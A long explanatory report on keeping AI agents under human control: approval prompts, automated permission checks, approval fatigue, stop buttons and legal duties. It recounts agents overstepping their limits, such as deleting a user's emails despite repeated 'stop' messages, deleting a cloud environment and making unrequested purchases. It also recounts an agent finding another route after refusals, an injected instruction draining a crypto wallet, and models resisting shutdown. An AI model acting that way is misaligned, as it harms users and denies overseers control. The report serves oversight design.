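Waghmare and Sufi counted how often an agent would pause for approval, but not how people would respond. The pauses interrupt Hanna either way, but they protect her only if she reads each request and refuses the bad ones instead of clicking "yes" without reading. Whoever sets the permissions therefore has to choose both which actions need approval and a form of approval that people can keep up.

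### Four ways to arrange approval

If an agent asks for approval before every action, the person sees exactly what is about to happen and doesn't have to rely on another program's judgement. The survey in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most products that pause for approval do so for single commands or calls. This constantly interrupts the person, and one participant in *When Should Users Check?* (2025) would rather do the work than check every step. But seven of the eight people in that part of the study also disliked confirming only at the end, when they had to search the agent's whole history for a mistake.

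The agent can instead present a plan, which the person approves once. "Pay the three invoices due this week, then file the receipts" is easier for Hanna to judge than three bank instructions. However, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch a low-level error, such as a wrong account number. The Greek photographer would probably have approved a plan to clear the project's temporary files, but the command named the wrong folder.

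In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 48 people supervised agents on live websites under four oversight strategies. The agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but people's ability to stop such an action once it appeared on the screen did not improve as much. The advantage therefore seems to come mostly from deciding early what the agent will do.

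A third option is an automated check, in which a separate AI model examines each proposed action and allows it, blocks it or refers it to the person. The model doesn't get tired or hurry to meet a deadline, but it can use only the user's written instructions, and Hanna leaves a lot unwritten.

Finally, the agent can run while a person watches and interrupts when needed. This suits work that the person can inspect and correct afterwards, like a draft translation. It doesn't help when an action finishes before anyone has read it, as with the deletion at PocketOS, which took nine seconds. It also requires the interruption to take effect, and some stop buttons do not reliably stop the agent.

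A product can apply different rules to different tasks. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), OpenAI's web-browsing agent Operator asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks.

### What people catch, and what a check catches

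The largest direct comparison concerns Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, which edits files and runs commands on their computers. Its automated check, called auto mode, lets the agent read files and edit the current project freely. Most other actions go to a separate model, which checks them against what the user asked for. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this model sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so that those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision.

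For Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the purpose. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. (Approving it ran nothing dangerous.)

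The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only six that the check had allowed. The rest follows by subtraction:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
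| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

A cautious deployer might allow an action only if it passes the check and a person approves it. On these figures, the two safeguards together would have stopped 943 commands (937 + 6), or 89.6%, against 89.0% for the check alone. That is a gain of about half a percentage point, and it would require people to answer every prompt. The testers also did little to catch what the check missed. They refused only 5% of those commands, compared with about 15% of the commands that the check blocked, though six refusals are too few to support a firm conclusion.

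If the check instead refers the commands it flags to a person who has the last word, a command is stopped only when the check flags it and the person rejects it. Had the testers answered as they did in the study, this would have stopped only the 137 commands in the top left cell, or 13% of the dangerous commands. The same two safeguards can stop nine in ten if either can block a command alone.

An independent experiment gives little support for the idea that people review requests more carefully when they see only the few that have been flagged. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people who don't work in software to supervise an AI agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. The agent proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the day's tasks and seven went beyond them. People who had to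 answer all 18 requests blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions. Another group saw only the ten requests that an automated check had referred to them, including all seven overreaching ones, and blocked 53.9% of the overreaching actions.

A third group wrote its own standing rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. This group did worst, blocking 97 of 245 overreaching actions (39.6%), although writing rules in advance looks like the most deliberate kind of control. The participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off the decision until the agent was at work. They then approved 133 of the 199 overreaching actions they were asked about. Yan recruited some of this group later than the others, and much of the overreach was mild, such as travel insurance for $12. Even so, Hanna would do better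 to write "never" for anything she doesn't want the agent to do at all.

### Approval fatigue

People review approval prompts less carefully as they see more of them, which researchers call approval fatigue. Anthropic's testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated check blocked at the same rate throughout.

Records of ordinary use are consistent with this but less conclusive. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of single permission prompts. That rate alone doesn't show that they approve without reading, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if 97% of the requests were harmless. Telling a careful reviewer from someone who always clicks "yes" requires a request known to be bad, as in the tester study.

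Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents. They evidently read the plans, or at least form a view of them. But users may reject a plan because it is clumsy or because they have changed their mind, so the figure doesn't show that plan review catches more danger.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. Of those 107, 33.6% said they had become less careful with requests over time, and 20.6% said they approved by default. Both figures are probably too low, since people tend not to report their own carelessness. Three quarters said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely, so many still pay attention when a request looks risky.

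Many prompts don't give users enough information to judge the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, usually because it showed a command without explaining its effect on the files. Yan's prompts described each action in plain words, with the amount or the recipient. This may partly explain why Yan's participants did so much better than Anthropic's testers, although Yan's session was short and more than a third of the requests deserved a refusal.

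A product that learns from its user's decisions can treat approvals given out of fatigue as a standing rule. If Hanna approves 40 calendar changes in a row because she is busy, the software may infer that she no longer wants to be asked about her calendar. For this reason, Salerno and colleagues advise against treating repeated approval as a stable preference.

Most agents look for an alternative when someone denies them a step, and that is often what the user wants. But one of their interviewees turned down several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and found another way to continue. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the agent was still respecting the limits behind the refusals. When Hanna doesn't want the agent to look for an alternative, she has to rule out the aim as well as the step, for instance by declining a transfer and adding "pay this supplier nothing until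 I say so."

### Watching instead of approving

Experienced users rely less on prompts. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looked at how behaviour in Claude Code varies with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By about 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions rose too, from 5% of turns among people with around ten sessions to around 9% among more experienced users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

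Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, in which people stop approving each step and intervene when something goes wrong. The figures are evidence against the simplest worry, that experienced users stop supervising. Salerno and colleagues also found that 69.2% of their respondents interrupt or redirect agents at work.

But the figures can't show that users' monitoring works, because nobody counted the harmful actions that users failed to interrupt. Users mostly interrupted to get the job done. In 32% of cases they were supplying missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Preventing damage was not among the common reasons, though some corrections may have prevented it. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more input. The change in approvals may partly reflect the product's settings at the time, which made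 newcomers approve everything until they learned how to turn that requirement off.

Bainbridge put the limit for effective monitoring at half an hour. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45, which is already past that limit. Anthropic also acknowledges that software is unusually easy to supervise, because a programmer can run the code and see whether it works. Hanna can't test a letter to her sister this way before it goes out.

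### Objections to handing approval to a machine

Anthropic was measuring its own product and had a commercial reason to want this result, because longer unattended runs make its models more useful. It reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. A week after publishing the study, it made auto mode the default for most subscribers. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) describes auto mode as the starting mode on every plan from version 2.1.283. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its Claude apps, so the change now also affects people who never write code.

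An outside vendor recorded the answers, and the finding that people approve too much has support from Yan and from Salerno and colleagues, who have no product to defend. The evidence for the 89% figure is weaker. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Willison (2026) accepts that constant approval prompts don't make people safe, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have gone through. He also wants independent confirmation of the company's claim that the check withstands deliberate attacks.

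Other results are less favorable. Anthropic's earlier article on auto mode reports that the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, while wrongly blocking only 0.4% of ordinary actions. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an early version on deliberately ambiguous requests and found that it let through 81% of the actions it should have stopped.

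The check therefore works much better for some kinds of danger than for others. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the risk but thought the user had given it more permission than they had. "Clear out the old files" might mean last month's drafts or ten years of invoices, and only Hanna knows which. A check works well when an action is obviously dangerous, as the planted commands were, but a person has better information when the danger depends on what the user meant, provided that they read the request.

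An attentive owner would probably catch more than the 13.6% that the testers caught. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had nothing to lose if a command destroyed it, and they knew less about the project than its owner would. But owners get tired too, and they would have to catch more than six times the testers' share to match the check.

Anthropic also used a model to grade real work sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, and flagged sessions aren't typical. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

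A deeper objection is that a machine's approval is not human control, however well the machine performs. This is correct in the sense of override used here, because a check that blocks a payment while Hanna is asleep is an automatic safeguard and doesn't carry out any decision she made about that payment. It could still carry out an earlier decision of hers if she set its rules, can see what it let through and can switch it off. In auto mode, users can add their own rules, but Anthropic supplies the fixed instructions and the default list of more than 20 kinds of forbidden action. Because Anthropic also makes the agent, this arrangement won't reassure someone who worries about depending on one provider.

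Keeping the approval prompt doesn't ensure that a person makes the decision, because users can approve without reading. A user's sense of control isn't reliable evidence either. Yan's participants reported a strong sense of control in all three groups, including the one that let most of the overreach through.

### When oversight excuses the system

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight when public bodies use algorithms, for example to assess people for benefits or bail, and found two flaws. People mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require, because they are poor at telling when an algorithm is wrong. Requiring oversight also lends legitimacy to flawed systems. An agency can defend a doubtful algorithm by pointing to the official who checks its results, and when the algorithm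 does harm, the blame tends to fall on that official rather than on whoever chose or built it.

Green proposed that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all, and show evidence that the planned oversight works, before the public reviews the decision.

Later evidence strongly supports Green's first claim. In both the tester study and Yan's experiment, people who could refuse bad requests let many of them through. There is less evidence on legitimacy. Yan's ratings show that supervisors can feel in control under an arrangement that protects them poorly, as one would expect if Green is right. But neither study tested whether having a supervisor makes the public or a regulator more willing to accept a bad system.

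Others have since moved in Green's direction for different reasons. Anthropic argues against laws that would require a person to approve every action, because they would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. This position suits a company that sells agents, but it is consistent with the evidence on prompts. According to a primer from the Social Science Research Council, based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, a supervisor needs to know what the system can do, see what it is doing, have control over it and be able to step in early enough. The primer argues that individual users shouldn't be responsible for meeting these needs. Hanna has no organisation to share that responsibility with, so she depends on what the provider builds.

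### The Kiro incident

In mid-December 2025, part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, went down for 13 hours. In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing four unnamed sources, linked the outage to Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. According to Gizmodo's account of the story, *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans*, Kiro had run into a problem while working autonomously and chose to "delete and recreate the environment".

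Engineers at Amazon normally need a second person's approval before making such a change. According to the newspaper's report, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, employees said the company treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave them the same permissions. Nobody required a second approval before the agent made this change.

Amazon disputes much of this. It says the cause was user error, a misconfigured role, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. The interruption affected one service, which customers use to analyse their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer enquired about it. Amazon calls the newspaper's claim of a second incident affecting AWS entirely false. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro requests authorisation before any action by default, and that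 the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

The two accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. An agent working with an engineer's permissions can do whatever the engineer can, so any mistake in those permissions also applies to the agent. Calling this user error may be accurate, but it also places responsibility on the person operating the system, as Green predicted. Kiro's default prompt could not have replaced the missing sign-off, because the prompt goes to the engineer who started the agent, and a two-person rule requires approval from someone else.

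Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. The Stack noted that the company had not specified who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers access by an agent. It would be safer to give the agent its own account with narrower permissions, and to make the system that carries out the deletion require a second approval, whether a person or an agent sends the command.

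Even then, approval guards against an agent's mistakes only when the approver knows better than the agent. In March 2026, after reports about separate outages on its retail site, Amazon said that only one had involved AI tools. In that case, an engineer who was fully in charge had followed inaccurate advice that an agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also told Fortune (2026) that it had not introduced new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools.

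### Spending a person's attention

If approval requests use up a person's attention, they should be saved for the actions where the person's answer matters most, which are those that nobody can undo and those that depend on something only the user knows. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on its models, only about 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude classified the actions, and nearly half came from software work, so Hanna's share of irreversible actions is probably higher. She should still get only a few requests a day instead of dozens.

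Hanna might let the assistant read and sort files without asking, and have it show her a plan for anything that takes several steps. A payment to a new account or an attachment to an outside recipient would bring up a prompt showing the amount, the recipient and whether she can reverse the action. An automated check could cover the rest, but it should be able to block an action by itself, with Hanna reviewing its refusals later, when she isn't in a hurry. Any request for her approval must come before the action, because she can't prevent something irreversible that the assistant has already done.

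### Testing with planted requests

Anyone can test whether approval works by planting requests that a careful person should refuse and counting how many people refuse them. Anthropic's method adapts well to this because it changes only the text of the prompt, and a wrong answer does no damage. The planted requests should resemble mistakes the agent has nearly made. For Hanna, these might include a payment to a supplier at an unfamiliar account number, or an email to one client with another client's manual attached.

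An approver can't surprise herself with requests she should refuse, but a colleague could mix ten of them into a hundred ordinary ones from last month's log and have her work through them at her usual speed. An organisation can plant them during normal work, after telling staff that it does this but not when. Some should come early in the day and some after 50 prompts, so that the difference in catch rates measures fatigue. The organisation should also count how many ordinary requests people refuse, because someone who refuses everything will catch every planted request but get no work done.

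The automated check should be tested on the same requests as the staff. Suppose a translation agency plants 40 requests that should be refused. Its staff refuse 14 and the check blocks 30, with 11 requests caught by both. If either can block a request, together they stop 14 + 30 − 11 = 33, or 82.5%. If the check can only refer the requests it flags to the staff for a decision, they stop only the 11 that both catch, or 27.5%. These rates are rough because the sample is small. The staff refused 35% of the planted requests, but their true rate could be between about 22% and 50%.

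The agency should look closely at the three requests that only the staff caught. If all three would have sent manuals to the wrong client, that action still needs a person's approval. Another prompt is unlikely to stop requests like the seven that got past everyone, so the agency should remove the permission that made them possible.

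## Building a stop that works

Even if Hanna chooses carefully which actions need her approval, she will sometimes see the assistant doing something she never wanted and have to stop it. Her command counts as an override only if it takes effect. Most agents have a stop button or command, but whether it halts the work depends on which program receives it and how much the agent can do in the meantime.

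### What the incident records contain

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, studied 695 incidents in which something went wrong between a person and an AI agent. The team, from Carnegie Mellon University, started with 3,754 records in two public databases of AI incidents and searched them by the names of 98 agent products, by the databases' own "agentic" tag and by the words "agent" and "bot" in titles. Removing duplicates left 950 candidates. The team checked each against the news reports behind it and excluded 255, about half of them because the system was not an agent. Their broad definition of an agent includes voice assistants and many chatbots.

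The team screened 280 of the 2,775 records that the search had not picked up, and 23 belonged in the study. At that rate, the search missed about 230 relevant incidents in the two databases, so the 695 are roughly three quarters of the total.

Two researchers developed the categories from a random 200 incidents and revised them over more than sixteen rounds. They ended with 12 types of failure, and one incident can belong to several. As a check, both coded the same 139 incidents independently and agreed closely. (Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.74 and 0.93 for the failure types.) They also coded autonomy as low if a person took part in each thing the agent contributed, and high if the agent made decisions and acted on them by itself. Four of the 12 types concern stopping an agent or repairing what it did:

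| Type of failure | What goes wrong | Incidents | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insufficient control | The user can't easily pause, redirect or limit the agent | 81 | 45 | 36 |
| No timely intervention | The failure is visible, but nobody has a real chance to stop it before it takes effect | 60 | 6 | 54 |
| Intervention or handoff failure | Someone tries to stop the agent or take over, and does not regain control | 42 | 25 | 17 |
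| No effective repair | Those affected can't undo the action, correct it or get a remedy | 42 | 22 | 20 |

These counts include only reported incidents, so they don't show how often such failures happen. The databases probably over-represent severe outcomes, consumer products and stories in English. The team also left out cases without actual harm, so the counts omit stops that worked in time and can't be used to calculate what share of stops fail.

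Almost all the incidents with no time to intervene involved high autonomy, although an agent that works through a series of steps should in principle leave someone time to step in. A financial company's agent, for instance, exported 45,000 customer records in response to a request worded as routine administration. Nothing required approval, and the log recorded the export only after the data had left, so a better stop button would not have helped. The researchers draw no conclusion from the size of the difference between high and low autonomy, partly because the highly autonomous systems are also newer.

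In other cases people noticed the problem while it was happening but could not stop it. An Australian telecommunications company's bot kept sending technicians out by mistake while staff tried to stop it. A German man's Alexa began playing music at full volume at two in the morning while he was out, and he couldn't turn it off from his phone. His neighbours called the police, who went in and unplugged it. People who regained control generally did so from outside the interaction, by using a second device, going through an administrator or, as in the Alexa case, unplugging the device.

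### An inbox and four messages

OpenClaw is an agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through ordinary chat apps. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta's superintelligence lab, set it to work on her email. By her account, she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and not to act until she told it to. Willison (2026) reproduces her account and describes her screenshot.

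The same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which an agent replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary to save space. The summary left out her instruction to wait, and the agent then began moving old emails to the trash.

At 6:00 pm Yue asked OpenClaw from her phone what it was doing. At 6:01 she wrote "Do not do that", at 6:02 she told it to stop and not do anything, and at 6:03 she wrote "STOP OPENCLAW". The commands kept running. One was to trash everything older than February 15 that was not on a list of emails to keep, and another included a note to keep looping until everything old was gone.

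Yue ran to the Mac mini that was running the agent. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* (2026) quotes her telling the agent afterwards that she could not get it to stop until she "killed all the processes on the host". By then the agent had deleted more than 200 emails. The OECD's incident entry, *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), also reports that remote attempts to stop the agent failed and that hundreds of emails were lost.

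The loss may not have been permanent. Wang, Zhu and colleagues call the deletion irreversible, but the commands in the screenshot moved the emails to the trash, where Gmail normally keeps them for 30 days. The story also comes entirely from Yue's own posts, and PC Gamer's *I had to run to my Mac mini like I was defusing* (2026) raised the possibility that it never happened. OpenClaw's own documents make her account believable, because they explain why her messages would have failed.

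OpenClaw compares each message with a list of stop phrases and ends the run if the whole message matches one. Any other message goes to the model as guidance to consider at its next step. Yue had typed longer versions of "stop", and a reply to her quoted by PC Gamer pointed out that "stop" alone would have worked, though she might have had to repeat it if several tasks were waiting. Test release 2026.2.24, numbered for the day after her post, added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the list (OpenClaw, 2026).

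By September, OpenClaw's help page *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* listed 20 English phrases for stopping a run, but "stop deleting my emails" was not among them. According to the page, users should ask the agent to end any background processes it has started, which is little help if the agent itself is causing the problem.

### A separate channel for the stop

A stop must therefore travel through a separate channel from the one that carries instructions. In the instruction channel, "stop" is just more text for the model to weigh against everything else it has read. The model may not process it until the current step ends, and compaction can later remove it, as it removed Yue's original instruction. OpenClaw's phrase list avoids these problems when the user's words match a listed phrase, because the software then ends the run whatever the model would have done. But a frightened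 person doesn't check the list before typing, so their words may not match.

The same is true of limits that people set in advance. Wang, Zhu and colleagues found that users typed prohibitions into the same channel as requests, where the prohibitions had no higher priority. If Yue had given the agent permission only to read her email, it could not have deleted anything, even after losing her instruction. When a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs nearby, it bought a dozen for about $31. If it had only been able to report what it found, it would have given the journalist a list instead.

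The rule concerns which program acts on the stop command and leaves open which device sends it. A button in a phone app can signal the program that runs the agent's commands directly, and that program can then refuse to run any more. This addresses the fair objection that the chat app is the one control people always carry, and that an unreliable stop in Yue's pocket might have been better than a reliable one on a computer in another place.

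Typing "stop" can remain a second way to halt the software. It would make sense for the software to pause on anything that resembles a stop and ask what the user meant, because Hanna could lose her inbox if it misses a real one, and an unnecessary pause delays her by only a few seconds.

### Cutting off access

Ending the process worked for Yue because the agent was running on her own machine. Hanna's assistant runs on its provider's servers, so she can't end the process herself. She can instead revoke its access at her bank and email service, which, as Perez explained, stops the action regardless of what the model outputs.

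Hanna needs to prepare for this by noting where each permission is held, probably in a short list on paper. She should also find out how long revocation takes, because some services issue access passes that keep working after permission is revoked, often for up to an hour. The bank holds the instructions for any payments the assistant has already scheduled, so she has to cancel those separately.

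Each function should have its own key. If one key covers a user's calendar, email and payments, she can only cut off the agent's access to all of them or none. A similar problem arises when the agent works under the user's login, because she can't lock it out without locking herself out too.

### Half-finished work

Stopping at an arbitrary moment can do damage. If the assistant halts after sending a payment but before recording it, the next run may pay the same invoice again. Moving a file usually means copying it and then deleting the original, so a halt between the two leaves a harmless duplicate. If the program deleted the original first, a halt before the copy could lose the file.

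Whoever builds the stop has to decide where each kind of task can safely halt. A reasonable default is to start nothing new, let the step in progress finish if it is short and harmless, and otherwise interrupt or undo it. The system should not assume that a deletion or an outgoing message is harmless.

The stop also has to cover queued tasks, because if it ends only the current task, the next one begins. In one of the Carnegie Mellon cases, an attacker placed instructions in the queue of an agent that traded cryptocurrency, and nobody saw them until about $106,200 had left the wallet.

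Automatic compensations work well when a hotel booking fails, but less well when Hanna has pressed stop because she no longer trusts what the assistant is doing. After a manual stop, the assistant should list the compensations it could make and wait.

### Telling people who is in charge

Whoever takes over after a stop starts without the up-to-date picture that Bainbridge's operators came in early to get. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, requires that the interface always show how control is divided between the person and the system. Users should not have to remember the state things were in before they stepped in.

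Other people also need to know when someone stops the system. In Herrmann's example, a homeowner overrides a false alarm, and the security company must then be able to verify that a resident did it and not a burglar. In Hanna's case, a notice could state that four of ten payments have gone out, six have not, the assistant's access to the bank is off, and a client still expects a reply by five o'clock. If she worked for an agency, her colleagues would need the same notice, or one of them might restart the assistant to clear the backlog.

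Herrmann also expects many employees to reject an AI's result only if their organisation's practices protect them when they do. If a stop turns out to have been unnecessary and the person who made it is blamed for the delay, the next person will probably wait longer.

### Between full delegation and shutdown

Many of the systems in the Carnegie Mellon incidents let users hand over authority but gave them almost no way to limit it. When Figma's design tool kept reproducing Apple's weather app, the company switched the feature off for everyone. If Hanna's only control is a full shutdown, she will hesitate to use it over something small, because her email and calendar would stop too.

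Herrmann calls the missing quality intervenability. A system has it if people can change what an automated process is doing for a limited time or in a single case, without shutting it down or permanently changing its settings. His taxonomy has six levels, in order of how much planning they demand:

| Level | What the person does | Herrmann's example | What Hanna might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Interrupts the process or rejects a decision, then lets the system resume | Halting automatic parking until some children have passed | Pause all payments until Monday |
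| 2 | Takes over in detail, or alters one decision | Driving by hand past a construction site | Write one difficult reply herself |
| 3 | Changes data, limits or rules for the present case | Lowering a car's speed through a scenic landscape | Cap each payment in today's batch at €100 |
| 4 | Makes a change to find out what happens | Raising an alarm's threshold to see whether it was needed | Hold back one payment reminder and see whether the client pays anyway |
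| 5 | Changes how the system will act in a future period or type of case | Reducing the garden watering for some days | Have no replies sent during her holiday |
| 6 | Adjusts several connected processes at once | Delaying several appliances until the sun is back | Put off the bookings and payments that depend on one late fee |

Herrmann derived the levels from a psychological theory of how people plan actions and has not tested them. He also found no complete intervention interface to study, only single features such as the party mode of a heating system. The order of the levels still seems useful for laying out a screen. A person in a hurry can manage level 1, so a pause should take one press, while holiday settings can go in a menu.

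In Herrmann's definition, an intervention ends by itself, after a set time or event, and the system takes over again. That part needs changing for agents. His reason for it is that some truck drivers switch off the braking assistant where other vehicles join the motorway, because it brakes when they don't want it to, and then forget to switch it back on. A button that suspended it briefly would be safer.

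This works for a brake because it is dangerous to be without one, but the risk with an agent that is deleting email is that it will start again. If Yue's pause had expired after ten minutes, the agent would have resumed deleting her email while she was still looking for the cause. A paused agent should stay paused until someone resumes it, unless the person who paused it chose an end time, as Hanna does when she holds payments until Monday.

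Narrowing means removing one permission and leaving the rest. Hanna could withdraw the assistant's permission to send email but let it keep drafting. She would lose little and would prevent the worst outcome.

Slowing the AI down has received less attention, but it may do more than either. Suppose the AI deleted Yue's 200 emails in four minutes, or 50 a minute. With a limit of ten deletions a minute, she would have lost about 40 by the time she reached the computer, even though her messages still failed. A limit also helps when nobody is watching closely, because nobody has to press anything. It would not have helped PocketOS, where a single command did all the damage. An action like that needs a delay before it takes effect, or approval beforehand.

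Herrmann recommends a permanent change to the system when the same intervention recurs. For example, if Hanna pauses an assistant every Friday afternoon, it should have a rule about Friday afternoons. This is a reason to keep a log of interventions, with a few words on why each was necessary.

### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must supply such a system so that the people overseeing it can decide not to use it and can "disregard, override or reverse" its output. Those people must also be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state.

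The duty applies "as appropriate and proportionate" and sets no maximum time for the system to halt. A "similar procedure" need not be separate from the channel used for instructions, so a regulator might accept a typed stop phrase, but it is not certain.

Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU amended the Act that July because technical standards and national authorities were running late. Under the amending regulation (Council of the EU, 2026), the duty begins on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives recruitment, credit checks and education as examples of Annex III uses, and medical devices, toys and lifts as examples of Annex I products. It advises companies not to count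 on another postponement, since the dates are fixed whether or not the standards are ready.

The duty applies to systems already on the market when it begins only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A company that buys a recruitment system in mid-2027 could therefore use it for years without a legal right to a working stop, so it would be sensible to require one in the contract.

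Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has applied since 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that a machine makes alone if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still give their view, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene.

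If an automated process at Hanna's bank rejected her loan application, she could use Article 22 to have an employee review it. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision under the article if the lender relies heavily on the score. But Article 22 only gives her a review of one decision, usually after the system has made it. It does not let her halt the bank's system or give her a way to stop her own assistant.

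### What providers promise about their models

Some providers have written rules for how their models should respond to a stop. Anthropic's constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave, lets Claude object to an instruction or decline to take part, but rules out resisting shutdown by deception or sabotage. OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, forbids OpenAI's models from adopting self-preservation or avoiding shutdown as goals of their own. A 2025 version also required long autonomous tasks to have a time or condition at which the model must stop unless someone renews its permission. That would protect a user like Hanna who had forgotten a task was running.

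Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models in September 2026. As THE Journal reported, the draft ranks human control above finishing a task and requires models to accept shutdown. Under the draft, a model should fail at a task rather than work around a rule. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

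Such promises describe what a company is training its models to do, and training doesn't always succeed. Some models have resisted shutdown in experiments. But Yue's case could have happened without any resistance, because even a perfectly obedient model can fail to stop if its software delivers the command late or as an ordinary remark.

According to The Next Web, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued in October 2026 that companies should treat an advanced model like any powerful insider who might make a mistake or be compromised. He said an authorised person should always be able to stop a model in the middle of a task. A company doesn't have to rely only on an employee's promise to leave the building when asked, because it can cancel the employee's pass. A company that agrees with Nadella has to give the authorised person a control that works without the model's cooperation.

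### A stop drill

The drill measures how many seconds the agent takes to halt and how many actions it completes in that time. Hanna can run one with 200 copies of old files. She tells the assistant to move them to the trash one at a time, and a friend says "now" at a moment she doesn't expect. She then tries to stop the assistant as she would in an emergency, with her phone wherever she usually keeps it. The times should come from the storage service's record, because the assistant's account of when it stopped is part of what she is testing.

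Suppose the assistant moves 40 files a minute:

| Event | Seconds after "now" | Files moved since "now" |
|---|---|---|
| Hanna presses stop | 20 | 13 |
| The last file moves | 35 | 23 |

The result follows from a simple multiplication:

actions completed = actions per second × seconds to halt = (40 ÷ 60) × 35 ≈ 23

Even if the stop had worked the instant she pressed it, she would have lost 13 files, because she needed 20 seconds to reach the button. Slowing the assistant to six files a minute would cut the loss to three or four, even with the slow stop. For payments, where even one mistake is too many, she could have the assistant announce each one a minute before sending it. If she objected as soon as she saw the announcement, her 35-second delay would still leave time to stop the payment.

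One successful drill under easy conditions is weak evidence that a stop works. Yue's agent had behaved well for weeks on a small inbox, so the drill should include a job long enough to trigger compaction. It should also include a stop request in the user's own words, a second queued task and a background process. A stop that fails one time in four would still pass ten drills in a row about 6% of the time.

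The agent also has to stay stopped. The technical guide site All Things How explains that OpenClaw's stop command in the chat ends only the current session, while a different command on the computer shuts down the program that runs it, and that people often confuse the two. According to OpenClaw's *Release notes* (2026) for version 2026.9.2, some interrupted tasks now resume after a restart. This is convenient after a power cut, but anyone who has stopped a task on purpose should check that it stays stopped by restarting the machine, waiting ten minutes and counting the files again.

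An organisation should run the drill with whoever is on duty at an awkward hour, including people who have never used the agent. Afterwards it can give the handover notice to a colleague who wasn't watching and ask which tasks are finished, which are outstanding and who is now responsible for those. If the colleague can't answer without asking the agent, the notice needs more work.

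## Keeping people able to do the work without the AI

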